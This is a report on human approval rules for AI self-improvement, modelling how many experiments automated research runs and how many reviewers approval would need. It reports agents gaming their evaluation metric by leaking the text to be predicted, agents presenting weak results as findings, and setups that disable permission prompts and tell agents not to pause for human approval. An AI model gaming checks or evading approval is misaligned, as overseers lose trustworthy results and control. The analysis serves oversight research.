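# Human approval delay and the experiment throughput of automated AI research

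## What an approval rule for AI self-improvement asks people to approve

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. They choose a change to how a model learns, write the code, run a test and judge the result. Most of this research relies on agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands without a person typing each instruction. Some proposed international limits on AI would allow a system to improve itself only with explicit human approval.

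An approval rule adds approval latency, the time from a request for approval to the decision, including waiting. This can lower throughput, the number of experiments or changes that a research program completes per unit of time. An agent can finish a small experiment in five minutes and begin another at once, but a person may well take longer than that to read the request and decide. Whether people can approve every step when agents run thousands of experiments a day depends heavily on what counts as a step, which the best-documented version of the rule does not specify.

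### The wording of the Beijing statement

That version comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between AI scientists from China and the West. The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and its participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. They drew up a list of red lines for AI development, published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". It also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

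Those two sentences are the whole rule. It does not define improvement or approval, and it does not name the approver, who could be an individual researcher, a company's board or a regulator. "Explicit" presumably rules out silence and defaults, but it still allows one signature to cover a year of work. "Assistance" is a stranger condition because, read literally, it requires a person to take part in the improvement as well as permit it. The rule does not specify how much help would be enough.

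The words "able to" also allow two quite different rules. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement from FAR.AI, whose Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting, paraphrases the line as a ban on developing systems that can improve autonomously. On that reading a company crosses the line by building an agent that could improve itself unapproved, even if a person had in fact approved every improvement so far. The other reading is procedural: improvement may go ahead, provided that someone approves it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, take the procedural view and add a condition of their own, that the people responsible must understand the AI-written work they accept. (Gillian Hadfield took part in the Beijing meeting, so this is at least one participant's later reading.)

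Later IDAIS meetings did not obviously settle the matter. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the 2024 Venice meeting, proposed that developers should have to show domestic authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as those from Beijing. That gives a government a role in judging compliance, but it does not make the government the approver of each improvement. The London meeting of 2026 dealt mainly with cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), which does not mention the approval wording.

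A rule could instead require that people be able to monitor and halt the research. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) opposes fully automated recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same) where nobody has the means to monitor it and, if necessary, halt it. Participants in an assembly on AI and nuclear weapons issued the declaration on 16 July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Under this condition, research continues until somebody stops it, so slow reviewers don't delay it. Under an approval rule, human reading speed limits throughput because the research can't proceed until somebody approves it.

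### The automated research loop

Much automated research follows a simple cycle. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, published a small and widely copied version in March 2026. The agent gets one graphics processor and one file of code that trains a small language model, and then works as follows:

1. It proposes a change, for example to the model's architecture or to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model during training.
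2. It edits the training file accordingly.
3. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
4. It reads the score, which measures how well the model predicts text held out of training.
5. If the score has improved, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous code.
6. It logs the result and starts again.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes nearly the same loop, using version-control software to store improved code with a "commit" and undo failed attempts with a "rollback". An experiment is one run of a modified setup that returns a score. A kept change is a modification that survives step 5 and becomes part of the system or its training recipe. Each experiment starts from the latest kept version, so kept changes accumulate, and later work builds on any unnoticed flaw in them.

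No person decides anything inside this loop. Fortune (2026) cited the analyst Janakiram MSV, who named it "the Karpathy Loop" and listed its components as a single file the agent may modify, a single objectively testable metric and a fixed time limit per experiment. The metric replaces human judgement. A person writes a page of instructions, called program.md, beforehand and reads the log in the morning. Karpathy advises users to "disable all permissions" when they start the agent, presumably meaning the prompts coding agents show to get approval before running a command.

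Others who adopted the loop instructed their agents not to stop for approval. The agent prompts in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), on tools for interpreting data, and *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), on medical AI, both contain the line "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue". In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents improved all three of their starting recipes without human intervention during the search. Requiring approval inside the loop would therefore reverse a deliberate design choice.

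In Karpathy's setup, a large commercial model such as Claude improves a separate and far smaller model, so it is not strictly self-improvement. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, find that no disclosed system yet sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The IDAIS clause about new systems "of similar or greater abilities" would bring a loop like Karpathy's under the rule once the training recipe it produces is used to train a model as capable as the agent.

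### Five units of approval

All calculations here use one invented case, the example program, to show how the choice of unit affects the workload. The program's agents run 3,000 five-minute experiments a day, of which 90 end in kept changes. Its 20 reviewers each spend six hours a day reviewing, for a total of 120 hours. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour from one processor, or 288 a day, so ten or eleven processors like his could run that many experiments.

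A step is whatever unit the rule puts in front of a person for approval. There are at least five candidates.

| Step | What the approver has to go on | Requests per day in the example program |
|---|---|---|
| Agent action | One command or one file edit | At least 15,000 |
| Experiment | A proposed change, with no score yet | 3,000 |
| Kept change | The altered code and its score | 90 |
| Large training run | A plan, a recipe and a hardware budget | Usually none |
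| Use of a new model | Test results for the finished model | Usually none |

The figure for agent actions assumes only five actions per experiment: edit, commit, launch, read the score, and keep or restore. Real agents do more. For instance, the agent in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* has instructions to read the error log and attempt a repair whenever a run crashes. The invented numbers give no rate for the two largest units, but both occur rarely. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies plan their models' main training runs months ahead and reserve dedicated hardware for them.

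People who write about oversight tend to mix these sizes. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep lists of the actions AI systems may take and the human approval each one needs, with examples ranging from modifying production code to launching training runs and deploying models. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors track "stage gates" such as large-scale training, internal use and external deployment, as well as individual commits and experiments. Separating internal use from external deployment matters especially for self-improvement, because a new model can take over research inside the company well before any customer sees it, and approval only at public release would come too late.

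On balance, the Beijing wording best fits the large units, the training run or the finished model. The clause about creating new systems suggests these units, and so does the enforcement plan in the same statement, under which governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Other words suggest smaller units. "Improve" suggests the kept change, since an experiment that the agent discards has improved nothing, and "able to" suggests the agent action, because what an agent is able to do depends on what it is permitted to do. But nothing in the text indicates that its signatories had thousands of small decisions a day in mind.

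Approving only large units, such as training runs, involves little review of individual changes. In 30 days the example program accumulates 2,700 kept changes, and a person who then approves a training run approves all of them at once, based on a plan and some scores. Companies appear to do this already, since Chan and colleagues refer to "training run sign-offs" as an existing workflow. A rule that required only such sign-offs might change very little.

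Besides their number, the smaller units pose a problem of timing. People approve an experiment before it runs, when there is no result to judge. They approve a kept change afterwards, so in the example program 2,910 experiments a day would run and be discarded without anyone's approval. That is acceptable if the danger lies in what the research produces, but less so if an agent can do damage while an experiment is running, for example because it has access to other computers.

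### Forms of approval

The unit determines what people approve. How they approve it is a separate choice that can make the same research program look very different. Suppose one of the day's 90 kept changes is a better schedule for the learning rate (the size of the adjustments a model makes during training), found by one of the example program's agents.

Under per-step approval, a person must approve each step before it proceeds. The new schedule and the other 89 changes each stay out of the training recipe until a reviewer has looked at the change's code and score and accepted it.

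Under sampled review, people examine a selection of the steps and the rest proceed unexamined. If reviewers draw nine of the day's changes at random, for example, there is a one in ten chance that anyone looks at the new schedule. The later discussion of sampling covers whether reviewing a sample can count as approving the steps outside it.

Blanket authorization is a single approval, given in advance, for a whole program of steps. On Monday the head of research signs a document that allows the agents to change anything in the training file for a week, and the new schedule goes in on Wednesday under that signature. Karpathy's arrangement is close to this because the person who writes program.md and starts the agent has in effect agreed to whatever it does to the training file overnight. The instructions in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* at least set a maximum number of loops, after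 which the authorization ends.

Nominal approval is a recorded approval of a step that the approver did not examine closely enough to notice a reason to refuse it. For example, a reviewer finds 30 requests waiting at the end of the afternoon, including the new schedule, and accepts them all in two minutes. Per-step approval can turn into this under pressure, even though nobody would adopt it as a policy. The log alone may not reveal the problem, because a careful approval and a careless one can leave the same entry. Chan and colleagues warn that a company's practice may differ from the permissions it documents and that human approval "could be perfunctory". Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". They also point to the definition behind Anthropic's published figures on research that its model Claude "leads", in which a human "supervises,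 course-corrects, and approves outputs". They argue that a person can do all of that without understanding the work.

The IDAIS wording does not help much in choosing between these forms. A human gives a blanket authorization explicitly, and a nominal approval is arguably explicit too. The wording excludes the two-minute reviewer only if "approval" means something like an examination that could have ended in refusal, and that meaning has to come from outside the statement. It still seems a fair reading, since a safeguard that can never produce a refusal for cause protects nobody.

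### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, which includes expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. High capacity doesn't guarantee adequate oversight, because a company with plenty of able reviewers may still decide that review costs too much.

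Automation can widen this gap by raising the demand for review and reducing the capacity for it. Demand rises because agents produce more experiments, code and decisions per day, they may make more errors than people do, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Capacity can fall because a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer potential reviewers, and those who remain lose the detailed knowledge of the code that comes from writing it. The results may also become harder to follow. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports similar expectations from a July 2025 workshop that included researchers from leading AI companies: fewer human-readable outputs, and less time to review them, under strong competitive pressure to move fast.

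Chan and colleagues also give reasons the gap could narrow. Agents leave extensive logs, which makes their work easier to audit than human work. A company can also monitor agents around the clock, which human workers would tolerate badly. AI tools may take over part of the checking, more capable systems may make fewer mistakes, and researchers who no longer write code have more time for review. This last reason looks the weakest because, as Chan and colleagues concede, researchers could spend that time on further capability work, which would again raise the demand for review.

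None of this is based on measurement. Chan and colleagues list mechanisms and propose metrics because there is little data. The metric that comes closest to measuring the gap, the rate of defects in AI-generated work under different levels of human review, is also among the more laborious to collect. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting by the leading companies on how much of their research is automated or how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems direct.

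## Records of how many experiments automated research runs

The best-documented automated research projects have run hundreds of experiments a day. A program that runs many short experiments at once could plausibly reach thousands. Anthropic probably has enough agents to do so, although it has published counts of agents and their actions rather than of experiments. The two projects with the clearest records kept changes from only about 3% and 6% of their experiments.

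### Counts from individual projects

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's autoresearch agent completed 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training, or 350 experiments and 10 kept changes a day. The keep rate, just under 3%, is close to the example program's 90 in 3,000. Running 700 five-minute experiments one after another would take 58 hours, so either the two days are approximate or Karpathy used more than one processor. The 20 changes also made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster, so at least some of them helped for reasons other than quirks of the small model.

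Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran the same software overnight to improve a model on company data and reported 37 experiments and a 19% gain in performance. If the run lasted ten hours, his agent's rate was about 90 experiments a day, a quarter of Karpathy's. Both men reported their own numbers on X.

The largest count from a single search is the 1,773 experiments run by ASI-ARCH, a system that designs new architectures for language models, as reported by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Each experiment trained a small model of 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The experiments took about 10,000 GPU-hours in total (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), or about 5.6 each, nearly 70 times as much as one of Karpathy's. The daily rate depends on how many processors work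 at once. 100 processors would finish about 425 such experiments a day, and 3,000 experiments a day would take about 700 processors.

How many of these experiments ended in a kept change depends on which tests a design must pass to count as kept. Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat the existing design that the team used as a baseline and passed the first filters. The team retested about 150 of those in larger models with 340 million parameters, and 105 of them, or 6% of the original experiments, outperformed the best existing designs. Five went on to a final test at 1.3 billion parameters. A rule that required approval of every kept change could have required 1,350, 105 or five approvals.

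The first of those numbers is a reasonable count of experiments, because ASI-ARCH builds on those results long before it runs the larger tests. It keeps a pool of its 50 best designs and creates each new design by modifying one of the top ten. After the first 200 experiments, the pool updates once for every 50 new results, so the whole search had only about 31 updates. A person could in principle approve each update instead of each experiment, but each approval would cover 50 results.

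*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs experiments in parallel. A language model proposes a batch of research ideas, a model writes the code for each one, and the system sends the resulting experiments to whatever processors are free. One search covered 800 ideas, in batches of 80, for pre-training, the initial training of a model on large amounts of text. Another covered 500 ideas for post-training, which here meant teaching an existing model to solve mathematics problems. Three language models each ran both searches, for a total of 3,900 ideas.

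Each pre-training experiment lasted 25 minutes. With enough processors to run all 80 at once, and no time spent generating ideas or writing code, this setup's theoretical maximum would be about 4,600 experiments a day. Many ideas never became working experiments. When a different model wrote the code, only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training ideas ran successfully, compared with 84% when it wrote the code itself.

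Other projects are harder to convert into a daily rate. In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents used a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing to close 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. If all nine agents worked continuously, they took less than four days. Nine agents running five-minute experiments back to back would complete only 2,592 a day, and these agents also had other work.

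With Weco AI's AIDE², it is also hard to decide what counts as one experiment. The system, which Weco announced in July 2026, spent eight days rewriting its own research agent and beat a version that experts had hand-tuned for two years, according to the technology site Noqta. Its inner loop is an ordinary research agent that runs experiments. Its outer loop changes that agent's tools and instructions, tests the altered agent and keeps it if it scores better. A single outer experiment can therefore contain many inner ones, and a person who approves an outer change is in effect approving a new research agent. AIDE² is much closer than Karpathy's loop to the self-improvement in the Beijing statement, because it improves the agent doing the research.

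### Karpathy's case for removing the person

The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* quotes Karpathy's conclusion about such loops: "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck". He had spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, and in one night his agent found adjustments he had missed, some of which interacted in ways that are hard for a person to notice. If a metric can show whether a change helped, a person's opinion adds little, and waiting for the person's next instruction leaves the hardware idle.

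He restricts the argument to work with an objective metric and expects slower gains in anything "softer". For work with such a metric, he predicts that all the leading AI companies will have swarms of agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones, with humans "(optionally)" contributing "on the edges", as Kahn quotes him. His complaint is about people who must prompt the agent, but a person who must approve its work would delay it in the same way.

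The argument depends on a reliable metric, and both of the larger projects had trouble with theirs. While Si and colleagues were developing their system, agents several times altered the model so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict, which produces an excellent score but a useless model. The team then fixed the evaluation settings and had the model predict one word fragment at a time in the final test. Xu and colleagues discard any design whose training error falls more than 10% below the baseline, because they assume it contains a similar leak.

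These fixes count somewhat in Karpathy's favor. In both cases people used their judgement once, on the test, and that protected every later experiment. Reading 1,773 proposals one at a time would have been a slow way to catch the same trick. But a fixed test only stops the kinds of cheating that somebody has thought of, and an agent that can write arbitrary code can cheat in many other ways. Some critics told Karpathy he had merely rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search model designs automatically. He replied that those methods were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from previous experiments. He is probably right, but the freedom to write arbitrary code also makes an unreviewed change riskier than it was under AutoML.

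When a research question has no metric, running more experiments may not help. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for running experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help and wrote up their results, which the original authors then graded as conference submissions. The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

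No one was delaying these agents, yet both finished with hours left and less than half of their model budget spent. They had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but a repeat of one test with a different model and different software had a similar outcome.

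In research of this kind, humans would most naturally approve the finished paper. There are very few such papers, but each takes a long time to judge. Kirgis and colleagues explain that they could study only two because proper grading takes days of work by experts on the exact question.

### What the companies report

The companies with the most automated research publish their own measures, but most of these don't count experiments. Anthropic's figures for August 2026, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, include about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If one in ten finished one experiment a day, the company would be running 3,000 a day. That assumption seems modest, but many of the agents may be doing engineering work that involves no experiments.

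The number of agent actions is much clearer. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or about 32 million a day, which is too many for people to approve individually. Software checks every action before it runs, usually within seconds. A separate system reviews finished work and passes about 50 cases a week to people.

Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at level 4, called "leads", it completes most of the task from a general request. Based on Slack messages and other internal records, Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above and none at level 5.

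The 26% is a share of the work and does not measure the number of experiments. A company could double its experiments without changing the percentage. Anthropic also classified its own work, using an index it describes as a prototype.

OpenAI published comparable measures in early September 2026, including how fast it runs experiments, how often its agents succeed, and how often people had to intervene in tasks of different lengths, according to Bodkin and colleagues. These numbers are also self-reported. The intervention rate is the closest of them to a measure of oversight, though like "leads" it does not show that anyone understood the work. It also leaves out how often somebody examined a piece of work and decided to let it through, which matters most for an approval rule.

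The one outside assessment so far covers only Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities and risks, worked with the company's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but considers that figure very uncertain. Staff told METR that research still advances mainly through people working with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions.

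METR measured progress by benchmark scores, so its result cannot be converted into a number of experiments, but it suggests some caution about treating activity as progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. A tenfold rise in experiments could likewise produce a much smaller rise in progress.

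Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

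In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low but, unlike the company, think it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is a reason not to rely entirely on a company's own classification of how automated its research has become.

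### How computing power limits the count

An agent can think of experiments much faster than a company can run them. The number it can run in a day is simple arithmetic:

experiments per day = processors × 24 ÷ GPU-hours per experiment

The table below applies this to three sizes of experiment. The last row assumes that ASI-ARCH's larger tests, about 155 in all, used the rest of the project's roughly 20,000 GPU-hours. Processors differ in speed, so the comparison is rough.

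| Experiment | GPU-hours each | Per processor per day | Processors needed for 3,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's five-minute run | 0.08 | 288 | 11 |
| ASI-ARCH, first stage | 5.6 | 4.3 | 700 |
| ASI-ARCH, larger tests | About 65 | 0.4 | About 8,000 |

The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. It rises quickly with model size because a bigger model usually needs more text as well as more calculation for each word. ASI-ARCH's five finalists had 65 times as many parameters as the first-stage models and trained on 15 times as much text, so each took nearly 1,000 times as much computation. Commercial models are far larger still.

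Research programs therefore run many experiments that need little compute, then test the most promising ideas in a few that need much more. Xu and colleagues chose models with 20 million parameters because they train fast enough to allow thousands of experiments, and used the larger tests to check whether the gains held. Karpathy's plan for promoting ideas "to increasingly larger scales" follows the same pattern.

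If an approval rule covers every experiment, nearly all the approvals will concern tiny models that the program will soon discard. If it covers only promotion to a larger scale, ASI-ARCH would have needed about 155 approvals instead of 1,773. Promotion is also a sensible time to look for hidden flaws. At the 340-million-parameter stage, Xu and colleagues applied their strictest check for designs that let a model see later text. As with any approval of large units, though, the person approving sees only the designs that were selected for promotion.

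A company can raise this limit by running smaller experiments or buying more hardware. Karpathy recommends training a smaller network as a proxy wherever the real metric is slow to measure. Recursive (2026), a start-up that builds self-improving AI, announced a $410 million agreement with Amazon's cloud business to run its automated research system. Its chief executive claims that the system's advantage will compound as its research loops run autonomously. That claim is promotional and isn't based on a measurement, but the size of the contract suggests that computing power is a serious constraint on this kind of work.

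Whether it will also hold back progress is less certain. METR was confident that Anthropic's speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, so the company may well be getting more out of each experiment, though it could also have shifted more of its hardware to small experiments. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in computing power, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. More efficient research could speed up progress considerably without increasing the number of experiments people would have to approve.

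### Which steps reach thousands a day

In the published figures, only agent actions clearly exceed thousands a day. Experiments could do so in any program with short runs and a modest number of processors. Kept changes would need a far larger operation, because 1,000 a day would take 35,000 experiments at Karpathy's keep rate and about 17,000 at ASI-ARCH's. A company with tens of thousands of agents might reach that rate across all its projects combined. Large training runs are far less frequent. METR's report covers three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, or about one a month.

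| Step | Evidence on volume | Thousands a day? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent action | About 32 million a day at Anthropic (Mint) | Yes |
| Experiment | 350 a day in Karpathy's test (Kahn); a ceiling of about 4,600 for the system of Si and colleagues | Possible with short, parallel runs |
| Kept change | 10 a day in Karpathy's test; 105 in the whole ASI-ARCH search (Xu and colleagues) | Not in a single project so far |
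| Large training run | Three at Anthropic in about four months (The Indian Express) | No |
| Use of a new model | Probably about as rare as large training runs | No |

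## Queueing theory: reviewers needed and the cost of waiting

Even when reviewers are fast enough on average to keep up, requests can wait for hours. With queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, a research program can calculate how many reviewers it needs and how long requests will take.

### Arrival rate, service rate and utilization

The arrival rate, λ (lambda), is the number of approval requests that come in per hour. The service rate, μ (mu), is the number that one reviewer can decide in an hour of uninterrupted work. A reviewer who takes ten minutes per request has a service rate of six an hour. Reviewer utilization is the share of available reviewing time that arriving work takes up. It equals λ ÷ μ for one reviewer and λ ÷ (number of reviewers × μ) for several. When utilization is above 100%, requests arrive faster than reviewers can decide them, and the backlog grows.

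Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the size of the backlog to the wait:

L = λW

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of requests in the system, including those under review, λ is the average number arriving per hour, and W is the average approval latency in hours, from submission to decision. If 30 requests an hour arrive and each takes two hours to get a decision, there are 60 in the system on average. The law holds for almost any queue that isn't growing, whatever order the reviewers work in. A company can therefore calculate its average latency by dividing the average number of requests in the system by the number arriving per hour, without timing each request.

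### Waiting times near full capacity

To predict W from the two rates, one has to assume something about how irregular the work is. In the simplest model there is one reviewer, requests arrive independently at random moments, and review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Then:

W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

With ten-minute reviews and 80% utilization, λ is 4.8 requests an hour, and W is 1 ÷ (6 − 4.8) hours, or 50 minutes. At 90% utilization, W is 100 minutes. At 99%, it is 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, and the reviewer spends only ten of those minutes on the request. Between 90% and 99%, the reviewer handles 10% more requests, but each request takes ten times as long on average. This happens because a busy reviewer has almost no spare time to clear the backlog after a burst of requests, and can't use a quiet hour to review requests that haven't arrived yet.

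Several reviewers who share one queue do much better than one reviewer working alone. The table compares one reviewer with 20 who each take the next request as soon as they are free.

| Utilization | Latency with one reviewer | Latency with 20 reviewers and one queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 1,000 minutes | 57 minutes |

When 20 reviewers share a queue, one unusually long review occupies one person while the other 19 keep handling requests. This benefit requires that every reviewer can judge every request. If only one of the 20 understands optimizers, requests about optimizers wait as they would with a single reviewer.

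Irregular arrivals push the other way. John Kingman published an approximation in 1961 for a single reviewer and any pattern of arrivals:

wait before review ≈ [u ÷ (1 − u)] × [(A + S) ÷ 2] × average review time

Here u is utilization, A measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, and S measures how irregular review times are. A and S are each the variance divided by the square of the average. Both are 0 for perfectly regular work and 1 in the random model above. At 90% utilization with ten-minute reviews, the random model gives a 90-minute wait. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the wait would fall to 45 minutes. If instead requests came in bursts that raised A to 5, the wait would rise to four and a half hours.

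Agents may well produce such bursts. Si and colleagues' system proposes ideas in batches of 80. If 80 requests reach 20 idle reviewers at once and each review takes ten minutes, the last 20 requests wait half an hour before anyone opens them, even if the reviewers have no other work that day.

### Staffing the example program

In the example program, 3,000 requests a day at ten minutes each take 500 hours to review. If each person reviews for six hours a day, that requires at least 84 reviewers, who would have almost no slack. Lowering utilization to 80% would require 105 reviewers.

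The program has 20 reviewers, who supply 120 hours a day. That is enough for 720 of the 3,000 requests that arrive daily, so the backlog grows by 2,280 a day. Each day's requests wait longer than the previous day's, so the waiting time never reaches a steady level. After 30 days, 68,400 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 95 days if the reviewers take them in order of arrival.

A real program would probably not let this happen. Agents that need approval to start an experiment would run out of approved work, and the program would settle at 720 experiments a day, 24% of its former rate. Letting the agents queue more requests would not increase the number of completed experiments.

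The result depends heavily on what each approval covers. The third column below assumes that each request takes ten minutes to review. The last column shows how long the existing 20 reviewers could spend on each request at 80% utilization.

| Step | Requests per day | Reviewers needed at 80% utilization | Time per request with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent action | 15,000 | 521 | 23 seconds |
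| Experiment | 3,000 | 105 | Just under 2 minutes |
| Kept change | 90 | 4 | 64 minutes |

Human reviewers cannot keep up with every action or experiment, but they can, at least on these numbers, review every change that is kept. At the largest volumes, no plausible amount of hiring would be enough. Reviewing Anthropic's roughly 32 million agent decisions a day would take almost 15,000 full-time reviewers, even at ten seconds per decision.

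### Latency with enough reviewers

Capacity, the number of requests that reviewers can decide per day, is different from latency, the time from a request to its decision. Hiring reviewers adds capacity and shortens the queue, but latency can never be shorter than the review itself. An agent whose experiments each build on the last has to wait the full latency for every approval.

A serial loop of five-minute runs completes 288 runs a day on one processor. If each run must first wait 60 minutes for approval, the cycle takes 65 minutes and the loop completes 22 runs a day. Even if a reviewer opened every request immediately and decided it in ten minutes, the loop would complete only 96. The same 60-minute approval adds 1.4% to the time needed for a three-day training run. The slowdown depends on the ratio of approval time to run length, so a rule that would severely slow small experiments might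 hardly affect large ones.

The agent can return to one run every five minutes by preparing experiments in advance. Each run takes 65 minutes including the wait for approval, so by Little's law this rate requires 13 experiments in progress. One is running and about 12 are waiting for approval, so the processor always has an approved experiment to start. Eight reviewers are still needed, because the processor still generates 288 requests a day.

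The drawback is that the agent designs each experiment without knowing the results of the 12 before it. If successes are independent and 3% of experiments end in a kept change, as in the example program, there is about a 69% chance that none of those 12 would have changed the code. The loss may therefore be modest, but there is some loss because an agent also learns from failures and could submit several versions of an idea that is about to fail. Some systems already work with similar delays by design. ASI-ARCH, for instance, updates its pool of designs only once for every 50 results.

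It is also uncertain how much a restored experiment rate is worth. Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that waste and repetition grow as a company puts more agents and computing power on a problem. He expects agents to do well at optimizing a single metric but much less well at making many ideas work together, which he considers the main skill of the best researchers. If he is right, a loop that falls from 288 runs to 22 loses less than 92% of its progress, and running 13 at once recovers less than the number of experiments suggests. But he argues from experience of building models and does not measure the repetition.

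### Nights and weekends

The formulas so far assume that somebody is always on duty. Agents work 168 hours a week, while a reviewer in the example program works six hours a day. If all 20 reviewers work the same six hours from Monday to Friday, a request that arrives at a random moment waits an average of almost 17 hours for the reviewers to start work. Low utilization doesn't shorten this part of the wait.

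A request waits longest if it arrives just after the reviewers leave at four o'clock on Friday. If they return at ten on Monday, it waits 66 hours, in which a five-minute loop could have run 792 experiments. When agents work all week but reviewers work only on weekdays, approving every experiment takes 117 reviewers instead of 84 at full utilization, and 146 instead of 105 at 80%. The time the 20 reviewers can give each kept change also falls, from 64 minutes to 46.

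Shifts would shorten the wait. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 5.6 people, each reviewing 30 hours a week, so 20 reviewers could staff three posts with a few people to spare. Three posts could handle 90 kept changes a day with little waiting if each review took ten minutes. If each took an hour, nearly four people would have to be on duty around the clock, so a small team has to choose between thorough reviews and immediate ones.

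Agents could instead build on changes still awaiting approval and undo them if a reviewer refuses. With an average wait of 17 hours, agents would keep about 63 more changes while each one waited for review. If these all belonged to one line of development, a single refusal could mean retesting all of them. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to approve a doubtful change. This would also break a strict per-step approval rule, because the research would continue before approval.

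### Idle processors, batches and ranking

A processor that waits for approval costs money without producing anything. Suppose a processor costs about $2 an hour and a reviewer about $100. A five-minute run on one processor then costs about 17 cents, an hour of waiting costs $2, and a ten-minute review costs about $17. For small experiments like this, the review is the largest expense, at about a hundred times the cost of the run. For a run on 1,000 processors, an hour of waiting costs $2,000, while a reviewer's entire eight-hour day costs $800.

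A delayed approval does not leave hardware idle if other approved work is ready to run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One said that a backlog of tasks was already waiting for computing power. At such a company, a delayed approval only changes which experiment runs next, as long as approvals keep pace overall. The interviewees also said that small experiments are limited mostly by the time it takes to write the code. Agents have since cut much of that time, so human approval could easily become the slowest stage for small experiments.

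Batching reduces the work by giving a reviewer related requests together. If agents submit 50 experiments that differ only in learning rate, the reviewer has to understand the setup only once. The example program's 3,000 daily experiments would make 60 such batches. At 30 minutes each, they would take 30 hours a day, a quarter of the reviewer time available.

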